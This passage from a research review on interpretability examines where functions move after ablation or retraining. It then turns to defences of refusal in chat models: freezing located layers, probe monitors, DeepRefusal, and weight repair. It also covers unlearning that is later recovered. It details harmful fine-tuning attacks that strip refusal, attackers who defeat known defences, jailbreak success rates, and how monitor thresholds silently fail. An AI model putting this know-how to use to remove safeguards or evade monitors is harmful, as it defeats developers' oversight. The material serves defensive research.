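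Models seem not to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may need these operations on every prompt and so keep dedicated heads for them. This lack of repair is less clear for induction heads, because larger joint ablations exposed redundancy. The heads that steer name movers away from the repeated name are also hard to replace, because they depend on a chain of earlier steps that later layers cannot easily repeat.

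The slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured roughly test whether the nearest capable layer responds most. They disturbed two name movers in layer 9, so layer 10 comes next. The average slope was about −0.03 for the four backup heads in layer 10 and −0.07 for the three in layer 11. Head 11.2, in the last layer, had the largest slope among the backups. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis because, as noted earlier, swapping the names may leave any "done" signal in place.

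In another example, McGrath and his colleagues ablated all of the attention in layer 18 of a model, and the attention in layer 20 compensated, but not that in layer 19. This is consistent with the hypothesis if layer 19 lacked the ability to compensate. But if researchers infer that ability from which layer responded, no result could contradict the hypothesis.

Measuring each head's ability before ablation would solve this problem. Rushing and Nanda came close when they gave the backup heads the name movers' usual input, but they tested only heads already known to be backups. Running the same test on every later head would produce a list of capable heads, and the hypothesis would predict that the first head on the list responds most.

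### Moving heads between layers

If a function could run equally well at any depth, distance would not help predict where it goes. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (Druzhinin, 2026) tested whether depth matters by directly moving attention heads in SegFormer-B5, a vision transformer used here to mark the parts of a photograph that show a person. The third of the model's four stages has 40 blocks and 200 attention heads.

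Druzhinin compared the effects of leaving each head in place, removing it, and moving it to a neighbouring block with its weights unchanged, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Across 390 moves, some useful heads preserved performance that the model would have lost if they had been removed, but others did not. Druzhinin also compared the moved heads with newly initialized ones and does not claim that the moved heads are always better, so the benefit may sometimes not depend on the function the head had learned.

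A head's weights are often not enough to preserve its function. In a test of 24 moved heads, retraining a head together with the MLP part just before it worked better than retraining the head alone. SegFormer also normalizes the input to a head's keys and values, shrinks its image grid with a convolution, and normalizes it again. Performance dropped sharply when moved heads used the new block's versions of these steps, especially the convolution, but held up when each head kept the versions from its original block.

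Many heads could move at once when that preprocessing was kept. Druzhinin first pruned the stage to 120 heads, then moved them from 40 blocks into 20, shifting none by more than four blocks. After a short retraining, the model scored 0.9607 on a measure of overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. A control that kept the heads in all 40 blocks and received similar retraining scored 0.9604, a difference within the sampling error.

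When a language model compensates for a lost head, it doesn't carry that head's preprocessing to another layer. A later head has to apply its own read weights to whatever its layer receives. This favours nearby components, where the residual stream has changed less, and components that already read the right directions. The comparison with SegFormer is loose, though, because language models have no convolution between the residual stream and their heads, so functions may move between layers more easily. Druzhinin also chose where each head went, so the experiment doesn't show where a function would go on its own.

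### Whether a destination holds in another model

Whether a function goes to the same place in two models with the same design and training data depends partly on whether the models develop similar heads.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 types of small language model from different random starting weights. They did 50 runs for each type that had two, four or eight layers, and five for each type that had 12. They matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run, measuring cosine similarity over a set of prompts. A head's stability is its average similarity to these best matches across all the other runs, and 1 means that every run contains a head with the same pattern.

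In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. The dip was deeper in models with more layers, and longer prompts lowered stability too. These figures somewhat overstate stability, because taking the best match out of eight or more heads raises the similarity even if none of them does quite the same job.

When the researchers let a head match heads in any layer, most best matches were at the same depth, although those for heads in middle layers often spread to neighbouring layers. The residual stream was more consistent between runs than the heads that write to it. Training with AdamW, which limits the growth of weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well those models predicted text.

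A forecast such as "head 10.6 will take over" cannot apply to another training run, because head numbers are arbitrary. Shuffling the heads within a layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The starting weights also affect which head learns what. In the two-layer transformer that Singh and his colleagues studied, any of eight heads could learn the same copying task when it was the only active head.

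A forecast based on role and depth is more likely to be right. The documented backups in GPT-2 Small are all in the last quarter of the model, where heads are usually more stable than in the middle. But heads with similar attention don't always do the same thing. Backup heads and negative heads both attend to the right name, yet they have opposite effects on whether the model predicts it. Bali and colleagues did not test which heads compensate for which, so nobody yet knows whether backups recur from run to run. They did find that the unstable heads within later layers tended to be more important, though the correlations were small and noisy. If that holds in larger models, some of the most important heads to forecast will also be the hardest to match between runs.

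### Predictors for retraining

With retraining, a function can move to more places, including layers before the damage, and the predictors are weaker. Lo and his colleagues suggested that a concept returns in neurons that already responded to something similar, but their own layer averages suggest the opposite. They also compared neurons before pruning and after retraining, so they already knew which ones had relearned the concept.

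Chen and colleagues found that circuits for skills moved more than circuits for facts when Mistral-7B was fine-tuned. The finding doesn't show where circuits go, and it comes from models with nothing removed.

How quickly a component learns by itself could also matter. In Singh and his colleagues' model, this predicted which head emerged first but not which emerged second. The second is the relevant one for ablation, because the head that usually emerges first is missing.

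The most dependable predictor of where a function goes is which parameters can change, since retraining cannot store anything new in frozen weights. This rules out some destinations but doesn't predict which of the remaining ones the function will move to. Frozen components can still behave differently when their input changes. In Schallon's experiment, for example, some frozen heads changed where they attended for this reason. A frozen component could likewise contribute more to a function after retraining changes the signal it receives from earlier layers. Research on freezing the layers behind refusal tests how much this matters in practice.

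### Forecasts made before the ablation

None of the studies described here predicted which component would take over a function whose backups were still unknown, then tested that prediction by ablation. Gong and colleagues came closest by picking dormant heads from the intact model, but they did this in the circuit whose backups researchers know best. Ahmad and colleagues fixed their list of candidate units before any intervention, but they offer weight alignment as an explanation of the slopes, not as a ranking made in advance.

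Ahmad and colleagues propose a conjecture that would allow forecasts before an ablation. A researcher could use the model's normal activations to calculate the dose the ablation will deliver, and the model's weights to rank the units that will seem to compensate. They suggest the conjecture may extend to removing a refusal direction or unlearned knowledge, but they have evidence only for self-repair.

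A fair test would start with a function nobody has studied this way. Researchers would rank every later component by attention, weights and measured ability, and publish the rankings before ablating the original component. They could then score each ranking by freezing the surviving components one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the repair. The rankings would have to beat a rule that picks late layers, which scores about 0.91 in the name-completion circuit.

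| Predictor | Process | What it predicts | Evidence | Tested before the destination was known? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the same token | Self-repair | Which head | Gong and colleagues: ROC-AUC of 0.96, or 0.79 within the last three layers | No | Moderate, in one circuit |
| Attention and copying, with a small direct effect | Self-repair | Which heads | Gong and colleagues: five chosen heads repaired more than matched controls | Partly: no ablation data used, but in a known circuit | Moderate, in one circuit |
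| Weight alignment | Self-repair | How strongly a unit responds, but not in which direction | Ahmad and colleagues: rank correlation of 0.73 over 81 units | Partly: candidates fixed first | Moderate; tracks the intact effect about as well |
| Position after the damage | Self-repair | Which components can respond | Follows from the order of computation | Known in advance | Certain, but broad |
| Next capable component | Self-repair | Which layer | Rushing and Nanda: self-repressing heads, with several counterexamples | No | Weak |
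| Similar earlier content | Retraining after pruning | Which neurons | Lo and colleagues: neurons and layer averages disagree | No | Weak |
| Kind of task | Fine-tuning with nothing removed | How far a circuit moves | Chen and colleagues: skills moved more than facts | No | Weak |
| Speed of learning alone | Training from scratch | Which head emerges first | Singh and colleagues: right for the first head, wrong for the second | No | Weak |
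| Which parameters can change | Retraining | Which weights can store the function | Follows from freezing | Known in advance | Certain for weights, but not for behaviour |

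## Protecting refusal by freezing or repairing a located region

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this. A few dozen harmful examples can remove refusal, and even harmless data can weaken it. If refusal depended on one small part of a model, a developer could protect it by freezing that part during fine-tuning. Several studies seemed to have found such a part.

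### Why refusal looked local

The best-known candidate is a direction in the residual stream. To find it, researchers average the stream over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then take the difference:

r = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless requests)

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing the component of the residual stream along a direction r, at every layer and position, made chat models answer requests they would normally refuse. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. This suggests a defence that keeps the direction intact or restores it if it weakens.

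*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a few adjacent middle layers as crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. The corresponding defence is to freeze those layers during fine-tuning. Refusal may also depend on specific attention heads. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), ablating 50 heads was enough to make Llama-3 answer harmful requests.

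Early results suggested that freezing might not work. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reports freezing the neurons most important for safety while fine-tuning on general instructions. Freezing preserved safety only when there were ten training examples and more than half of the neurons were frozen. One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen neurons.

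A single direction also doesn't fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including those on safety grounds and those for tasks the model can't do. The sets have different directions, and some refusal components remain after ablation. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

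### The depth at which refusal recovers

Lee and colleagues tested whether locating refusal helps to defend it. They simulated an attacker who fine-tunes a model on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and ran this attack on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They mainly measured the share of harmful test requests that a model refused explicitly and in fluent text. A reply can be harmless without being a refusal, so they also used a separate classifier, Llama-Guard, to judge whether replies were unsafe.

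To locate the damage, they ran the original and attacked models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's whole residual stream with the original's, for the prompt and every token of the reply, then let the attacked model's remaining layers finish the computation. If refusal returns, the changes to those remaining layers aren't enough to remove it by themselves; otherwise, they are.

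Refusal returned abruptly with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, supplying the original state at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests, while supplying it at layer 15 restored refusal on 77–91%. Lee and colleagues define the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer at which supplying the original state produces at least half as much refusal as supplying it at the last layer.

Transplanting a state restores refusal only if the state comes from a suitable prompt. When it came from an unrelated harmless prompt, refusal never rose above 10%. In the middle layers, a state from a different harmful request restored about half of the refusals. Recovery therefore depends on what the state represents and isn't just a side effect of disrupting a harmful reply.

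### Freezing the region and repeating the attack

Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to roughly the recovery depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The ranges in the table cover three training runs, and layer numbers start at zero.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack, with freeze | Recovery depth without freeze | Recovery depth with freeze |
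|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | First 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | First 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | First 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | First 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 36–40 | 43 |

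The freeze did not preserve explicit refusal in any of the six models. Lee and colleagues also froze the layers that the safety-layers paper had identified in four other models. Refusal still fell from more than 0.92 before the attack to 0.00–0.19, and freezing an equally wide band elsewhere gave similar results. The original tests of those layers used ordinary instructions or data containing a backdoor. Both sets of results can hold if freezing protects refusal from training that weakens it incidentally but not from training aimed at removing it.

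A wider freeze did not generally solve the problem. When the attacker could change only the four lowest layers, refusal still fell to 0.32 or less in all six models, so freezing a middle band leaves the model open to attack through the layers below it. The two OLMo models resisted when only the last layer could change, with refusal at 0.66–0.73 in the smaller model and 0.90–0.96 in the larger one. But freezing that much would leave a legitimate user little of the model to adapt.

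### Moving the damage without moving the function

With a freeze, the recovery depth has to lie above the frozen layers, because those layers are identical in the original and attacked models and replacing their output changes nothing. A small shift in recovery depth to just above the frozen layers is therefore weak evidence that the damage moved, and in OLMo-2-7B the recovery depths with and without the freeze overlap.

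The result for Llama is more informative because the recovery depth jumped about ten layers past the boundary. Lee and colleagues also varied the boundary in this model. Freezing layers 0–5 left the recovery depth at 15, which the attacker could still change. Freezing layers 0–17 moved it to 27 or 28, and freezing layers 0–23 moved it to about 29 or 30.

When the attack could train every layer, its changes above layer 15 were not enough to remove most refusals if the model received the original state at that layer. When layers 0–17 were frozen, its changes above layer 24 were enough. Training had made the last layers suppress refusal, which had not been necessary when it could change the earlier ones. As more layers were frozen, the total change to the weights fell to 0.55 times its size without a freeze, but the average change to each trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times.

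The frozen layers still process the prompt exactly as before, but later layers no longer turn the result into a refusal. Only the site of the damage moves, and refusal doesn't reappear anywhere. This differs from a function moving after an ablation, when a backup head or a retrained neuron takes over the lost work.

Another experiment suggests why the damage can occur at so many depths. In undamaged models, removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal, so the signal must persist to the output, and changes to many different layers could interrupt it. The recovery depth also didn't match the last place where the undamaged model writes the refusal direction. That last write was above the recovery depth in two models and below it in two others. The recovery depth shows where this attack acts when unrestricted, but that isn't enough to identify a place to defend.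 Research on editing facts has found a similar mismatch between where a fact seems to be and where an edit works best.

### Where freezing does help

Freezing protects refusal against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama's refusal rate stayed at 0.91–0.96 when the layers were frozen, but fell to 0.00–0.05 without freezing. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model left the refusal rate at 0.16–0.24, so the location mattered. The defence still worked at ten examples but had failed by 25.

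The limit varies between models. OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all of its refusals at 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept only some. In Yi, freezing layers at the other end of the model worked almost as well, so the benefit did not depend much on location. The attack on OLMo-2-13B failed at five and ten examples even without a freeze, so those runs could not show whether freezing protects refusals.

Freezing the region could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, since a customer's data may contain a few harmful examples by accident. When five of 100 training examples were harmful, the Llama model with the frozen region kept a refusal rate of 0.74–0.92 and still learned the customer's task. Without the freeze, the rate was at most 0.10. With 15 harmful examples, the rate was only 0.08–0.14 even with the freeze.

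Each of these datasets had 100 examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of harmful data from the effect of the number of harmful examples. The number may matter more, because the freeze failed at a similar number of harmful examples when all of the data was harmful. If so, the freeze could fail on a dataset of 10,000 examples even if only 1% were harmful.

In all six attacked models, freezing also lowered the share of replies that Llama-Guard rated unsafe. The share fell from 0.89–0.95 to 0.23–0.63 in OLMo-2-13B, but only from 0.94–0.98 to 0.89–0.92 in Llama. Across the six models, safe replies with no explicit refusal rose from 7% to 30% of the total. Two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. A typical one restated the request and then called it illegal.

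### What a monitor can still detect

A developer could instead monitor the model's internal state for signs of a harmful request. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each original model's residual stream to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They then applied the probe unchanged to the attacked models.

The probe still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 over 72 tests, which covered the six models at four depths each. But its original threshold no longer separated the two groups reliably. Accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 tests, compared with 50% for guessing.

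Suppose the probe flags prompts that score above 0, and harmful prompts score about 3 while harmless ones score about −3. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, harmful prompts score about −1 and harmless ones about −7. Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so the ROC-AUC is 1, but the probe no longer flags anything. A developer who checked only the ROC-AUC after fine-tuning would miss the failure.

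Resetting the threshold helps and requires only harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues set it so that about 5% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm, then tested Llama on new prompts. Balanced accuracy, which gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, rose from 60% to 71% on average. Since 4–9% of harmless prompts triggered false alarms, this implies the probe detected only about half of the harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold also slightly reduced accuracy on a model fine-tuned on harmless data, so it isn't safe to do automatically after every update.

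The surviving signal is also weak evidence that safety training survived. In three models that had never had safety training, new probes separated the same prompts almost as well, with ROC-AUCs of 0.907–0.944 compared with 0.946–0.976 in the safety-trained versions. Much of the ability to distinguish these prompts therefore comes from pretraining. This fits Zhao and colleagues' proposal that harmfulness is separate from refusal, in which case a monitor may be able to read the harmfulness signal even when the model doesn't refuse.

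### Repairing the weights and checking the repair

If an attack changes the weights mostly along a few directions, a defender might be able to reverse it without knowing the training data. Lee and colleagues split the change to each weight matrix into directions ordered by size, then removed the two largest. In four models, this restored refusal to 0.76–1.00 after short attacks that changed only the attention weights. Removing two random directions never brought refusal above 0.26, though it also removed less of the total change.

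How well the repair worked depended on how the attacker had trained the model. On Llama, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate after a short attack on the attention weights, 74% when training also changed the MLP weights, and 35% when that training ran longer. Neither variation was designed to defeat the repair. An attacker who knew about the repair and spread the change over more directions reduced the recovery to zero.

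Lee and colleagues turn these failures into five checks for a defence based on a located region:

1. Test it against an attacker who knows about it. Freezing and removing the top two directions both ended with no refusal under such an attack.
2. Report the range in which it works. The Llama freeze held at five harmful examples and failed by 100.
3. Test harmless requests as well. Writing the refusal direction back into an attacked Qwen model restored refusal to 0.98, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.
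4. Compare it with a matched control. Projecting the weight changes onto directions linked to safety training restored refusal after the attacks designed to evade repair, but so did simply shrinking the changes to the same size.
5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector calibrated on harmless fine-tunes flagged only 3 of the 14 cases in which removing the top two directions had failed.

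The fourth check is the equivalent of retraining an intact copy, the control that studies of relocation often lack.

### Training refusal to survive ablation

A different kind of defence uses compensation deliberately. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, fine-tune a model to refuse while they ablate its refusal direction at random. Their method, DeepRefusal, resembles dropout aimed at a single direction. At each layer l and token position t, the residual stream h becomes

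h′ = h − Qₗ Mₗₜ r(r·h)

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and Q and M are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The direction disappears only where both are 1. At p = 0.5, this happens at about a quarter of the combinations of layer and position. The method also ablates the outputs of attention and MLP layers in the same way, and trains the model to refuse even after its reply has begun with harmful text.

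To test the result, Xie and colleagues ablated the refusal direction throughout the trained model. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B.

| Ablation probability p in training | Harmful requests answered under ablation | Harmless requests refused without ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
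| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The model trained at p = 0 received the same data without ablation, so extra refusal training can't explain the improvement. Most of the benefit appears between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, possibly because at low values the direction remains in enough places for the model to keep relying on it. At p = 1 the direction is missing everywhere during training, so the model has to refuse by other means. The drawback is that the model also refuses more harmless requests.

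The results for Llama-2-7B suggest more clearly that refusal had changed its internal form. After DeepRefusal, ablating the direction from the original model had no effect, and the model answered 0.0% of harmful requests. When a direction extracted from the newly trained model was ablated instead, it answered 36.9%. Refusal no longer depended on the old direction but still depended partly on one that researchers could find. These tests measure behaviour, so they don't identify the components that took over.

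Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply the same idea to neurons. They find the neurons whose activity differs most between closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They freeze these neurons and set them to zero in stages, starting with the most important, while training the rest of the model to prefer safe replies. By the end of training, any refusal must come from other neurons. They then restore the original neurons, so the model should have more than one way to refuse.

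This defence relocates refusal by retraining, which makes it harder to remove by pruning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko searched the retrained models again for safety neurons and pruned the ones they found. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, this attack scored 0.81 on the original Llama-3-8B and 0.11 on the retrained one. Ablating the refusal direction scored 0.75 before retraining and 0.05 after, although the retraining had targeted neurons and not that direction. The gains were smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, where the pruning score fell from 0.74 to 0.33 and the ablation score from 0.57 to 0.30.

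The retrained Llama-3-8B refused 1% of harmless test requests, compared with 48% for a DeepRefusal version. Both methods train on prompts from the same benchmark as the test, so neither figure measures how the models would treat unfamiliar harmless requests. Both papers exclude fine-tuning attacks, so it is unknown whether spreading refusal more widely would protect it against the attack that defeated freezing.

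### Refusal that no longer needs its direction

Ablation during training may not be necessary to make refusal independent of a single direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on three harmless tasks in turn. Without protection, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, averaged over six task orders. They then mixed safety examples into the training, using them to train the model either on written replies or to match the original model's logits.

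| Llama-3-8B | Similarity to original refusal direction | Refusals removed by ablating its current direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 69% | 5.8% |
| Trained on written replies | 0.83 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Trained to match logits | 0.995 | 71% | 4.9% |

The model trained on written replies answered the fewest harmful requests, even though its refusal direction had changed more and ablating that direction hardly affected its behaviour. In Mistral-7B, training on written replies also changed the direction more and made the model answer far fewer harmful requests, but ablation had a modest effect under both methods. A defence that preserves the direction could therefore preserve something that refusal does not depend on. Training on written replies also raised Mistral's refusals on a difficult set of harmless requests from 13.0% to 66.4%.

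These results seem to conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, who found that ordinary refusal training left Llama-3-8B highly vulnerable to ablation. The difference may come from how each team found the direction. Xie and colleagues searched across layers and positions for the direction with the strongest effect, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always extracted it from layer 12 in Llama. If the best layer changed during fine-tuning, the latter might have ablated a direction that no longer mattered and missed one that did.

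### Restoring the original direction at a new layer

Even harmless fine-tuning data can change which layer's refusal direction has the strongest effect on refusal, just as ordinary fine-tuning often changes circuits. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two chat models with versions fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The strongest layer moved from layer 14 to 12 or 13 in the three Llama-2 versions. In Gemma-2, it moved from layer 31 to 21 after medical training but stayed at 31 after financial training.

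Small shifts like those in Llama-2 could be noise. The procedure picks the best of many candidates using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, so two neighbouring layers with similar scores could easily swap ranks. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with new prompts would show how often this happens.

Chhabra and colleagues then added the refusal direction back by editing the weights of one layer in the medical Llama-2 model. They measured how often an automated jailbreak, which adds misleading text to a request, succeeded:

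| Direction added | At the original layer (14) | At the new layer (13) |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 20% | 4% |
| From the fine-tuned model | 27% | 25% |

Without the edit, the jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time. The original direction at the new layer worked best, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the best layer for intervening but that the old direction was still useful. However, the two layers are adjacent, and switching between them made little difference on the other safety tests.

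The refusal signal at layer 13 was about a quarter weaker after fine-tuning. Almost none of this loss came from changes to that layer's own weights, so it must have come from changes in the input from earlier layers. Restoring layer 13's original weights would therefore have done little. Adding the refusal direction at layer 13 works because it replaces the lost part of the signal. A frozen component can likewise behave differently when its input changes.

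Their full method, SPECTRA, limits the edit to the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + α r rᵀPW

where r is the original refusal direction, P keeps only that active part and α sets the strength. For a harmless prompt, PW should produce little output along r, so the edit should have little effect. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, the rate of mistaken refusals changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points.

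SPECTRA's benefit varied widely between models. In the finance version of Gemma-2, it reduced the automated jailbreak's success rate from 66% to 1%, and the share of plain harmful requests the model answered from 21% to 0%. In the finance version of Llama-2, the jailbreak's success rate fell only from 62% to 47%. The researchers also had to choose the strength of the edit separately for each model.

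This kind of repair is more likely to work after ordinary fine-tuning, which may leave refusal mostly intact. Before the repair, the three Llama-2 versions still refused every plain harmful request and failed mainly under attack. Lee and colleagues tried writing the original direction back into Llama-3.1-8B after deliberate harmful fine-tuning, using several strengths and ranges of layers. The best attempt restored refusal to only 0.37, compared with 0.92 in the original model.

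## Removing knowledge from a located part of the model

The goal of unlearning is to remove specific information from a trained model, such as memorized personal data or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, without retraining the model from scratch. Many methods first locate the knowledge and then change only the weights that seem to store it.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

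In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is the place that stores it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts known to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. This method adds random noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer predicts the answer. In one example, noise lowers the probability the model gives "Seattle" as the Space Needle's location from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Layers that bring the probability back up carry information about the fact.

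They then used ROME, a method that edits one MLP layer, to give each fact a false answer, and repeated this at nine layers. Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was stronger, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

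ROME's average score in that experiment was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little in harder problems, including erasing a fact. Across several problems and editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact builds up gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit shows only that the answer has changed, and the old information may still be in the model.

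Causal tracing might also have located the facts inaccurately. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, avoided this problem by planting synthetic facts in known sets of weights. A localization score identified the right set with a ROC-AUC of 0.981, yet the set that stored a fact was the better one to update for only 17 of 36 targets. Updating low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to the model), regardless of where the fact was stored, worked better for 35 of the 36. The best weights to update also depended on the training objective, since equal-sized sets chosen for two similar objectives shared only about a quarter of their members. These comparisons measure how much the model forgets and how much else it loses, but not whether the forgetting lasts.

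Localization sometimes helps. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that, in a model that handles images and text, updating the MLP layers with the strongest tracing effects removed knowledge of people's identities while preserving other abilities. Updating the same number of other layers either removed too little knowledge or damaged the model. Attention layers also had a strong tracing effect, but updating them barely reduced the knowledge, so tracing alone would not have identified the right layers to update.

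### Three reasons knowledge can return

Knowledge that seems to be gone often returns after further training. The table gives three possible explanations and a test for each.

| Explanation | Condition of the model after unlearning | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The original weights still hold the knowledge, but other parts block its use | Train on unrelated data, or on only some of the removed facts | Facts missing from the new training data return |
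| Untouched copy | Unlearning changed one store of the knowledge and missed another | Ablate the suspected copy | The surviving or recovered knowledge disappears |
| Relearning elsewhere | Little of the knowledge remains, and new training builds it again | Compare relearning speed with a model that never had the knowledge | Both models learn at about the same speed |

If a fact returns after retraining on data that doesn't contain it, the model must have kept it, either because the fact was only suppressed or because a copy was left untouched. Ablation can distinguish these explanations if researchers know which components to ablate, although self-repair may hide the copy's contribution. Relearning speed shows whether something useful remained in the model, but not where it was stored.

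### Recovery from partial or unrelated data

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which retraining cannot reteach the answers. They removed a set of independent facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Knowing when one event happened, for example, doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated event. Their measure was

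recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. The first raises the model's error on unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text. The second, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), disrupts the internal activations that harmful prompts produce. The third trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, including hazardous knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had left other abilities mostly intact. The rate does not subtract lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions, so it would be above zero even if no knowledge remained, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

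The result was different for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a control model that had never learned the birthdays, and it answered at most 31.2% correctly. The other two methods may therefore have removed most of the fine-tuned facts. Tests that teach a model new facts can make unlearning seem more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

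To check that their test could detect suppression, they stored the knowledge in a known part of the model. They froze the second half of the layers and taught the birthdays to the first half, reaching 98% accuracy. They then froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, although the weights that stored them had not changed. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

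The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, recovering some facts might not recover the others. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it was only hidden.

Recovery after training on unrelated data is even harder to explain as relearning. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that such training almost completely restored performance after RMU and another unlearning method. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depended more on similar sentence structure than on a shared topic, so if training on one harmless dataset fails to restore the knowledge, training on another still might.

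Those two results don't show where the suppression occurs. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning to find out. The states stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger change for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. This suggests that unlearning mainly changed how later layers use the knowledge, as harmful fine-tuning did to refusal in partly frozen models. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison does not test whether the early layers contain the facts.

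### Targeting the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the usual localization methods select the wrong components to edit. When a model recalls an athlete's sport, some MLP layers first add the sport to the representation of the athlete's name. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure effects on the output tend to select the later components, and editing those may leave the sport where other components can still extract it.

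The researchers found the lookup layers by training probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and choosing the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, fine-tuning the same number of parameters for each main localization method. Finally, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes. Models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing recovered the true sport for up to 63% of the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers.

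Guo and colleagues also used probes to measure where the original knowledge remained. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes could still read the original sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. This is more direct evidence of suppression than a change in answers, because it shows that the old fact is still inside the model while the output gives a new one. Edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of the original sport.

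The evidence for an advantage in relearning comes from a single task. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport, relearning was too easy under all methods, because a few examples revealed the pattern. On a more varied set of facts, no method allowed any relearning. The 20% figure is also hard to interpret. With three possible sports, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so if the figure is a plain accuracy, the model was probably still giving the false answers it had learned, and the true answers could be either gone or suppressed.

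### When researchers know which weights hold the facts

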